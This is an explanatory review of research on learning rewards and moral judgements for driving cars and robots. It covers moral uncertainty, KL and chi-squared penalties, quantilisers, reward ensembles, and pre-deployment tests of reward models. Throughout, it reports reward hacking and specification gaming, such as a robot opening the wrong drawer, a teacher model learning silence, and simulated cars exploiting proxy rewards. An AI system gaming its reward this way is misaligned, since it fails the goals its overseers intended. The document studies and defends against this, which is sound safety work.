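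A rule learned from one case applies wherever the same facts hold, so a single piece of feedback, good or bad, can affect many other cases. Dargasz suggests that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it puts rescue first and so pushes one person off a bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would be appalled, but they could find the priority that caused the push and argue about it, which is hardly possible with the weights of a reward model.

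In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people for much simpler reasons for their preferences. A person drives a racing car in a learned simulator, where accidents do no damage. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and can add that a choice was about safety, for example because the car in the other clip drove onto the grass. The training data records an ordinary preference as 0.75 and a safety preference as 1.

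These numbers are target probabilities for a Bradley-Terry model. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 points between the clips, whereas a target of 1 pushes the gap up for as long as training continues. Safety therefore gets more weight but can still be traded off against other goals, and the researchers' choice of 0.75 helps to set the rate. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the justifications could make driving significantly safer, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

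### Uncertainty between moral theories

All these methods require a designer to decide which moral rules are right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) ask what a system should do when its designers find several moral theories plausible. The obvious method is to score each action under each theory, weight each score by the designers' credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be correct), and add up the weighted scores.

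In a trolley problem with five people on one track and one on the other, a utilitarian scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5. A duty-based theorist, who counts only the harm that the system itself causes, scores them at −1 and 0. If the system gives both theories equal credence and averages their scores, diverting gets −1 and doing nothing gets −2.5, so it diverts the trolley. But duty-based scores have no natural unit. The theorist could have scored causing a death at −10 without changing how the theory ranks the options, but diverting would then average −5.5 and the system would do nothing.

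Ecoffet and Lehman mention that researchers might infer a common scale for moral theories from experts' judgements, but this would again mean learning from human judgements. Their own proposals give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its scores are in.

In Nash voting, a separately trained agent represents each theory and gets a fixed budget of votes, which count in proportion to the theory's credence. When there is only one decision to make, every agent spends its whole budget on the action its theory ranks highest. The theory with the most credence then wins, whether the trolley would hit two people or two hundred. Nash voting also ignores compromises, such as diverting the trolley towards two people when the alternatives are pushing a large man onto the track to stop it or doing nothing and letting it hit ten.

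| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Diverting is nearly the best option for a utilitarian and not bad for a duty-based theorist, but Nash voting only ever chooses pushing or doing nothing.

Variance voting rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, then adds them up, weighted by credence. If this is the only dilemma the system faces and both theories have equal credence, diverting scores 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27, so the system chooses diverting, the compromise option.

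The weakness of variance voting is that an option nobody wants can change the result. In the dilemma with five people on one track and one on the other, variance voting diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than half of the credence. Adding a third option that harms 300 people, which scores −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the duty-based theorist, raises that threshold to 89%, even though both theorists rank the new option last. It spreads out the utilitarian scores so much that rescaling almost erases the difference between one victim and five. Similarly, the unpopular swerve to the right changed the result when raters' votes were pooled.

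A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no voting method without chance can avoid every such problem. Any such method that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single theory determine every outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the best method may depend on the theories and the application. They tested their own methods only in small grid worlds, and someone still has to supply the credence for each theory.

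### The case against a complete ranking

A system that maximises one score has a complete ranking of outcomes, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that high-stakes systems should not have a complete ranking. The argument relies on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people.

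One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four judgements that many people find compelling:

- Start with a small population, A, in which everyone is equally and very happy. Make them all happier still and add a large number of people whose lives are just worth living. This is no worse than A.
- Replace these people with the same number of people who are all equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the people just added. If enough people were added, this is at least as good, because the inequality has gone.
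- Make everyone slightly better off. This is better.
- Their lives are still only just worth living, and A is at least as good as any population like that, however large.

The first three judgements imply that the final population is better than A, but the fourth implies that A is at least as good. No complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four, so any system that ranks populations by a single score must violate at least one.

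Eckersley proposes making the uncertainty explicit in the objective, either by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or by giving each comparison a probability. In a circle like this one, at least two comparisons must stay unranked, because if only one did, the others would settle it. If each comparison has a probability instead, the correct ranking, whatever it is, contradicts at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. At least one judgement must therefore have a 25% or higher chance of being wrong, or at least 1/n in a circle of n judgements.

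People cope with such conflicts every day, but the theorem still applies to a system that learns its values from them if it learns a single score, because a single score is a complete ranking. Some philosophers would give up one of the judgements, for example by accepting that a huge population with lives just worth living can be better than A. They may be right, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a powerful system while there is so little agreement.

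A more practical objection is that a system has to do something even when its ranking gives no answer. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a better option or doing nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal. A hospital system that helps allocate treatment can usually wait for a doctor, but a car can't. If the car does nothing by default, it has the same preference for inaction that it could have learned from raters' omission bias. nuTonomy's rulebooks can leave trajectories unranked, but the company's developers then fill the gaps until the planner has a complete order.

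The car on the bend never has to compare populations of different sizes, so this theorem doesn't show that a consistent ranking of its manoeuvres is impossible. Eckersley accepts that crash dilemmas have had too much attention and is more concerned with weapons, criminal justice and medical resources. Welfare, freedom and fairness probably conflict in similar ways in those areas, but each conflict would need its own impossibility proof.

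### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers who know what they want may still leave part of it out of the reward they write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer meant, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward where there are only dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will later drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

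The inference works backwards from the tests. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if the behaviour it produces in the test environment is good by the designer's true standards:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(c × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test environment)

Here c measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. The tests contained no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains the written reward as well as one that gives lava no weight. The robot ends up fairly sure about the reward for grass and completely unsure about the reward for lava.

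The robot also has to be cautious. Suppose the route round the lava is worth 8 points, and the route through it is worth 10 plus the unknown value of lava, which is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A robot that maximises the average goes through the lava, because that route is worth 10 on average, but a robot that maximises the worst case goes round, because the lava route could be worth 0. In simulated grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots combining inference with this kind of caution did substantially better than robots that took the reward literally.

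The same reasoning could help with the raters whose diagram left out the passenger. If the developer recorded that no diagram showed anyone inside the car, the system could infer that the ratings are no guide to passengers' safety. But the method treats the designer's choices as reliable in the situations the designer tested. If the diagrams show pedestrians and the raters have an omission bias, the system will treat that bias as good evidence of what they want. Caution is also harder for a car than for a robot that can go round the lava. On a motorway, stopping because of an unfamiliar object may be the most dangerous choice, and in an unavoidable crash every option may be unfamiliar.

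## Limiting how hard a policy optimises the reward

The robot that goes round the lava gives up some reward because its reward function might be wrong. Developers can apply the same caution more widely by accepting that a learned reward has errors they haven't found and limiting how far training optimises it. Most methods do this by keeping the new policy close to the base policy, whose faults are more familiar.

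### What the KL penalty guarantees

The KL penalty in the standard training objective is the usual way to limit optimisation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty firmly guarantees only that an outcome the base policy never produces stays impossible. But almost any accident is possible under a policy that imitates human drivers, so the greater concern is how common a rare harm can become.

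Suppose the base policy causes some harm once in a million decisions. If training keeps the KL divergence from that policy below 0.1, the harm can still rise to 1.2% of decisions, and with a limit of 1 it can rise to 9.5%. The limits allow such large increases because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase, averaged over the trained policy's decisions. If the harm becomes 10,000 times as common, each harmful decision contributes 9.2, but only one decision in a hundred is harmful, so together they add about 0.09 to the average. The 1.2% and 9.5% figures are worst cases, which the policy approaches only if the reward model scores the harm far too high.

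The standard objective also doesn't limit how far the policy can diverge, because a large enough gain in reward outweighs any penalty. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with this objective, the penalty stopped mattering once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything, so they built a policy that could not exceed a set divergence.

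The KL penalty helps in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.4, compared with 9.2 after training without the penalty and 16.8 after training with it. Kwa and colleagues argue that the penalty can't fully explain such successes, because it could fail if the reward's errors were heavy-tailed.

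### Stopping before the true reward falls

The true reward often rises before it falls, so a developer could stop training at the peak, but they would have to find the peak without seeing the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

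The stopping rule depends on the angle between a training step and the proxy reward. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward by the score it gives each of those actions. These lists have the same length, so a training step and a reward are both arrows in the same space, and a step raises a reward if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. At first, training moves roughly along the proxy's arrow. Once the policy has stopped choosing some actions altogether, it can't reduce their frequency any further, so later steps turn away from the arrow. If the developer knows that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, every step within 60 degrees of the proxy also raises the true reward. The rule is to stop when the next step would be more than 60 degrees from the proxy.

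In tests the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle, which a developer may not have. In the example of the car and the wall, the scores informed raters would have given are at 90 degrees to the learned ones, once the average is subtracted from each. The rule would have stopped training before the first step, which would have been right because any optimisation made that car worse. But a developer who knew the angle was 90 degrees would already have known that something was badly wrong with the diagrams.

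### Staying in familiar situations

Almost every learned reward is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues instead base their definition on why designers choose a proxy, which is that it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

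In Pan and colleagues' motorway task, high average speed goes with short journeys until a policy keeps cars parked on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. The definition allows a proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches, and an optimised policy may well reach them.

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, and small changes in these can take a system somewhere very different. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an insulin controller trained to save money. It becomes slightly more likely to give slightly less insulin. Each choice looks much like the base policy's, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. (For a chatbot that writes a single answer,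 penalising actions and penalising situations come to the same thing.)

They therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each combination of situation and action. They measure the change by the χ² divergence, which is the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. A policy that visits half of the base policy's situations twice as often, and the rest never, has a divergence of 1. The guarantee is

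true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. At a divergence of 1, the proxy gain can't exceed 1. If r is 0.9, a proxy gain above 0.44 is enough to prove that the true reward has risen. If r is 0.5, it takes 0.87.

The experiments used three of Pan and colleagues' tasks. For insulin, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the rewards, making the patient's health the true reward and cost the proxy. These are the median true rewards (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

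| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalising actions prevented disaster in all three tasks, but in two of them it did only about as well as leaving the base policy alone. Penalising visits did better in all three. However, the table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a developer can't tune the penalty this way.

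The guarantee also applies only to policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained by Laidlaw's method still reached situations outside that range. The method uses a neural network to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is, and the original version trained this network too little for it to do this well. Training it for longer greatly reduced the visits to unfamiliar situations. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no such visits by any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

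Liu and colleagues' method considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and trains the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. As expected, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method. The two methods' guarantees become positive at exactly the same proxy gain, so the new one doesn't prove that any more policies are improvements. Liu and colleagues also excluded from the worst-case scores any runs that reached situations the base policy never visits, which could be the most important runs for a car, and reported separately how often they occurred.

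### Sampling from the top tenth

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any outcome can become than under a base policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. A 10% quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks one at random from the top tenth, with the same relative probabilities as the base policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base policy.

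Discarding nine tenths of the base policy's probability and rescaling the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining action by ten, so no outcome can become more than ten times as likely. A harm that the base policy causes once in a million decisions can happen at most once in 100,000, however wrong the reward model is about it. Best-of-N has a similar limit. The policy can choose a harmful action only if at least one of the N candidates is harmful, so ten candidates make a harm at most ten times as likely.

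The KL penalty and the quantiliser come from the same family of penalties, according to *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The KL penalty, which penalises the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, gives the exponential reweighting described earlier. Penalising the logarithm of the largest ratio gives a quantiliser. The χ² divergence lies between the two. The choice of penalty greatly affects rare harms, even among policies that are as far from the base policy as a 10% quantiliser is.

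| Quantity limited | Value for a 10% quantiliser | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 20% |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 0.3% |
| Largest ratio of new to old probability | 10 | 0.001% |

The ceiling applies to whatever the quantiliser chooses between, so it matters whether it chooses between single actions or whole plans. Suppose a crash requires six unusual choices in a row, and the base policy makes each of them 10% of the time. It then crashes this way once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth at every step could make all six choices every time, which would make the crash certain. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Ranking whole plans avoids this problem, but the car then has to commit to a plan or rank the plans again when something changes.

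Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the limit on harm holds if the reward model misses only harms, but can fail if it also misses benefits. Suppose half of the base policy's manoeuvres carry an unscored harm of 10 and the other half an unscored benefit of 10. These cancel out under the base policy, but the top-scoring tenth could all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that if missed harms and benefits can be of any size, only exact imitation of the base policy has a guarantee.

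Carey also tried quantilisers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using recordings of people as the base. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but earned reward for leaning forward, and the fully optimised policy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three tasks. A quantiliser that used the top 1% also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied. Carey suggests that errors in learning from a limited set of recordings can undermine the theory. The pinball data contained 380 recordings, so the top tenth contained only 38.

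### Asking several reward models

The methods so far limit the policy's distance from the base policy, regardless of where the reward is wrong. To try to detect where it is wrong, the developer can train an ensemble of several reward models, for example on different parts of the data, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. A cautious score might be the lowest of the models' scores, or their average minus a penalty for the spread.

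Using the lowest score from several reward models can catch errors in unfamiliar cases. In an earlier example, a reward model gave 5 to a rare dangerous manoeuvre when safe manoeuvres scored 1. If five models score the dangerous manoeuvre at 5, 0, 1, −1 and 0, the average is 1, which makes it look as good as a safe one. The lowest score is −1, so a policy that uses the lowest score avoids it. The models' scores differ because the human ratings did not determine how to score such a manoeuvre.

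An error in the ratings themselves produces no such disagreement. If every diagram leaves out the passenger, every model learns that hitting the wall is worth about 1, and the lowest of a hundred scores is still about 1. The same happens with an omission bias that all the raters share. Adding models, like adding raters, reduces only the part of the error that varies between them. A developer who treats agreement between models as confidence will be most confident where the data is consistently biased. The models can also agree by accident on cases that nobody rated, for example by all rewarding length.

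(The spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model returns measures something else, the extent to which raters used different standards. It stays wide however much data there is, whereas an ensemble's disagreement should shrink.)

Liu and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble on a chatbot task. The ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward, and its worst-case result was lower than their method's. They conclude that ensembles alone are not enough, but note that an ensemble could supply a better proxy for their method to optimise. This was a single test on text, by researchers with a rival method, so it is weak evidence about driving.

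Penalising disagreement between reward models can also make a car less safe. Raters see few emergency stops, so the models may disagree about them, and the penalty would then discourage the car from braking hard when it should.

### The smallest correction for a known bias

A developer who already knows about a bias that the raters share can address it more directly. Shapira and colleagues take the policies that show a named behaviour no more often than the base policy does, and pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the fully trained policy. This preserves as much as possible of training's other effects.

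They show that a developer can reach this policy by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every action that shows the behaviour, then training as usual. As before, training multiplies the behaviour's odds by m₁/m₀, the averages of exp(β × r) with and without the behaviour. A penalty of λ multiplies m₁ by exp(−β × λ), so the penalty that leaves the odds unchanged is

λ = log(m₁/m₀) / β

or zero if the behaviour wasn't going to grow. If every close pass of a cyclist scores 1 and every wide pass 0, the penalty is 1, and close passes stay at 5% instead of rising to 51% at β = 3.

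The penalty needed depends on how hard the policy optimises. In the example with the mistaken scores of 5, dangerous manoeuvres become rarer at β = 1, so the formula gives a penalty of zero. At β = 2, the penalty has to be 1.7. It controls only the total share of dangerous manoeuvres, which stays at 5% of decisions. Nearly all of them are now the kind with the mistaken score, which has become about a hundred times as common as before. A developer could have prevented this by naming that kind separately, but would first have had to discover it.

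Computing a separate penalty for every situation would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the behaviour's average frequency from rising. The frequency could still rise in some situations if it fell in others. Either version needs a detector that recognises the behaviour during training. For sycophancy, the detector must distinguish agreement from politeness or neutrality. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit them. They did not test their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

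### Is the base policy safe enough?

Apart from ensembles, these methods mostly take the base policy as the standard of acceptable behaviour. If it passes cyclists too closely 5% of the time, Shapira's correction still allows this 5% of the time, and a 10% quantiliser allows it up to 50% of the time. The penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments also kept policies close to mediocre ones. In the insulin task, the policy trained with the χ² penalty on visits made 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, but in the pandemic task it made only 11%.

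A further problem for a driving system is that the base policy is usually an imitation of good drivers, and a policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the drivers. Suppose good drivers never overtake on a blind bend, but the imitation does so once in a thousand bends because its training data included too few of them to rule it out. If a new policy overtakes at the same rate, its KL divergence from the imitation is zero for this choice, but its divergence from the drivers is infinite because they never overtake there.

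Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. When something happens for the first time, a careful imitator can't rule out that people would respond in some simple way it has never seen. Optimisation can then make that unlikely response common. If the new event and the reward are both simple to describe, the policy can achieve nearly the highest possible reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator, however much data the imitator has learned from. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and that number falls extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, but Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

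An experiment with a real language model, Mixtral, tested for the same effect. The policy played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the base policy. When the total KL divergence allowed for the conversation was 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. When the limit was 10, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with partial success. Another language model judged the base policy's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the teacher limited to 10, and in 89% of comparisons with the teacher limited to 20.

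A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the base policy can always do something that the base policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy had moved further from real people than from the base policy that imitated them.

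Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and staying silent after that added very little. Allowing the same total divergence over a longer conversation did not make silence rarer, and under the larger limit silence became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per step. A car that averages a divergence of only 0.01 per decision reaches a total of 10 after a thousand decisions.

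Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the drivers gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true model of the drivers is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the drivers. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. They suggest that an ensemble of imitators might approximate one, but are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. A car would also have to ask for help well before it reached the bend.

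Even if the base policy is good, a developer needs a long record of its decisions to show that it is. A quantiliser's ceiling of one harm in 100,000 decisions depends on the base policy causing no more than one in a million. To establish that with 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million independent decisions without any such harm, drawn from the conditions in which the car will drive.

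## Testing reward models and policies before deployment

A record of three million safe decisions takes a long time to collect, so developers usually begin with two quicker checks: that the reward model scores successes above failures, and that the policy succeeds more often as training goes on. Luo and colleagues found that both checks can pass while the policy learns to fail in a particular way more often.

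### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

Luo and colleagues started from a policy that imitated demonstrations. They trained it in ten separate runs, five using scores from the visual reward model Robometer and five using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each resulting policy then made 512 attempts, and the simulator recorded which drawers had moved.

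| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the simulator's measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Training on the reward model Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measurement raised success at least as much, but wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The starting policy, task and training method were the same, so the reward caused the difference. Three more training runs with each reward gave the same result, and training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both success and wrong-drawer failures.

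The problem carried over to a physical robot arm, which made 120 attempts under each condition. After training on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts, and successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. After training on the simulator's measurement instead, wrong-drawer failures rose to 10.0% and successes to 20.0%.

Whether the robot trained on Robometer is worse than the untrained one depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. Suppose a success scores 1 and an attempt that opens nothing scores 0. Training did more harm than good in simulation if opening the wrong drawer scores below −0.94, and on the physical robot if it scores below about −0.4. Opening the wrong cutlery drawer is probably less harmful than that, but opening the wrong medicine drawer could be far more harmful.

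### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Luo and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the untrained policy's attempts Robometer got 0.850, but when they compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures it got 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = λ × accuracy against wrong-drawer failures + (1 − λ) × accuracy against other failures

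Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which was 72 of 424, or 0.17. Robometer's accuracy was 0.539 against these failures and 0.914 against the others, so its overall accuracy was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall accuracy would have been 0.76.

Robometer detected that a drawer had opened, but its scores depended little on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

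The success rate rose because most of the untrained policy's failures achieved almost nothing and scored very low. The average score was 0.32 over all attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Under the exponential reweighting formula, successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common at the expense of other outcomes, and wrong-drawer failures don't have to score higher than successes for this to happen.

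Stronger optimisation can eventually lower the success rate. In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer watching the success rate would have noticed the problem in that run, but not in the runs in the table.

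### A check to run before training

Luo and colleagues turn this explanation into a test that needs only the untrained policy. The developer runs that policy once on the test scenes, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all of them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, the developer should expect training to make those failures more common.

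An outcome's score has to be compared with the score of whatever the policy would otherwise have done. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the average over all attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the red cube. The developer therefore had to compare the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct ones.

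Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if a near-red decoy was in that position, and training raised them from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes were swapped, training on the same reward model eliminated wrong stacks. A developer who had tested only the swapped arrangement would have concluded that Robometer was safe to optimise.

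The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Where no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On videos of the physical robot before training, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 while all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

### A repair and the check's record

If a reward fails the check, optimising it less strongly only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues instead changed the reward model's input. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's final state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, so opening it earned no reward.

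Policies trained on this re-rendered reward improved about as much as those trained on the simulator's measurement. In the arrangement where Robometer had made wrong stacks common, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%. Giving a zero to any attempt that moved an unnamed object did not work on the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

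Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The last column gives the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under training on true success.

| Task and reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures | Difference from true reward (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer | Rise (made after training) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, another starting policy | Rise (made after training) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
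| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Rise | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | No rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy second | Rise | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, decoy first | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy second, near-red or blue | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy second, re-rendered Robometer | No rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

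All nine predictions were right. This is good evidence, though it comes from one team and two tasks, and several rows share a starting policy. The check also predicts only the direction of a change, not its size. Wrong-object failures rose by about 4 points in one flagged case and by nearly 50 in another. The tester also has to know which alternatives to compare an outcome with. Any completed stack probably scores well above a failure to stack anything, so a tester who compared each outcome with the average over all attempts might have flagged the harmless arrangements too.

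### The same check for moral errors

The drawer study involves no moral judgement, since the instruction names a drawer and the simulator records which one opened. But the check needs only a label and a score for each attempt, so developers could try it on the errors in moral judgement described earlier.

| Suspected error | How to label it | What to compare its score with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a cyclist too closely | The simulator's record of the distance | Wider passes in the same scenes |
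| Pulling out in front of a motorcyclist whom the raters couldn't see | Whether the motorcyclist had to brake | Dropping back in the same scenes |
| Preferring whatever happens by default | Pairs of scenes with the default reversed | Intervening in the same scenes |

In the motorcyclist example, raters who saw only the front camera view preferred pulling out. The check would flag this reward even if the reward model predicted the raters' preferences perfectly, because the label comes from the simulator, not the raters.

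To check for omission bias, the tester could adapt the deer test by having the reward model score two versions of a crash. In the first, the car will hit two pedestrians unless it steers towards a third. In the second, it will hit the third unless it steers towards the two. A reward model that scores staying on course higher than steering in both versions favours inaction.

Re-rendering would also work for some moral errors. If people disown the preference for executives over homeless people, the developer can render every pedestrian as the same plain figure before the reward model scores the scene. Omission bias is harder to remove this way. The developer could show the reward model only the outcome, but that would also erase the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which some people endorse after careful thought.

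Nobody has yet reported such a test on a driving reward. If the people who label the attempts share the raters' bias, they will label the error as acceptable. The test can also miss rare manoeuvres with mistakenly high scores, because a few hundred attempts may not include any.

### What crash rate would the reward accept?

Testers can find some faults in a reward without running any policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks for hand-designed driving rewards and applies them to rewards from 19 research papers.

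Several checks concern how the designers built the reward. Knox and colleagues ask whether it omits an outcome that matters, counts one twice, or rewards a style of driving instead of a result. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving style. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably at the roadside. It is also a warning sign if designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right, because nobody knows how the adjusted reward works in scenes they didn't try. All eight research teams that described their design process had worked this way.

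Other checks compare whole drives. A car that crashes halfway to its destination has surely done worse than one that stays parked. Yet seven of the nine reward functions that could be tested on this pair scored the crash higher.

A further check finds the crash rate that a reward would tolerate. It looks for the probability p of a successful trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

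value of staying parked = p × value of a successful trip + (1 − p) × value of a crash

At that point there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway,

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash. Then p is 0.9, and with trips of 10 km the reward favours driving over parking as long as the car covers more than 95 km per crash. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard is unfair.)

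A realistic crash penalty might teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues say developers can avoid this by starting from a better policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

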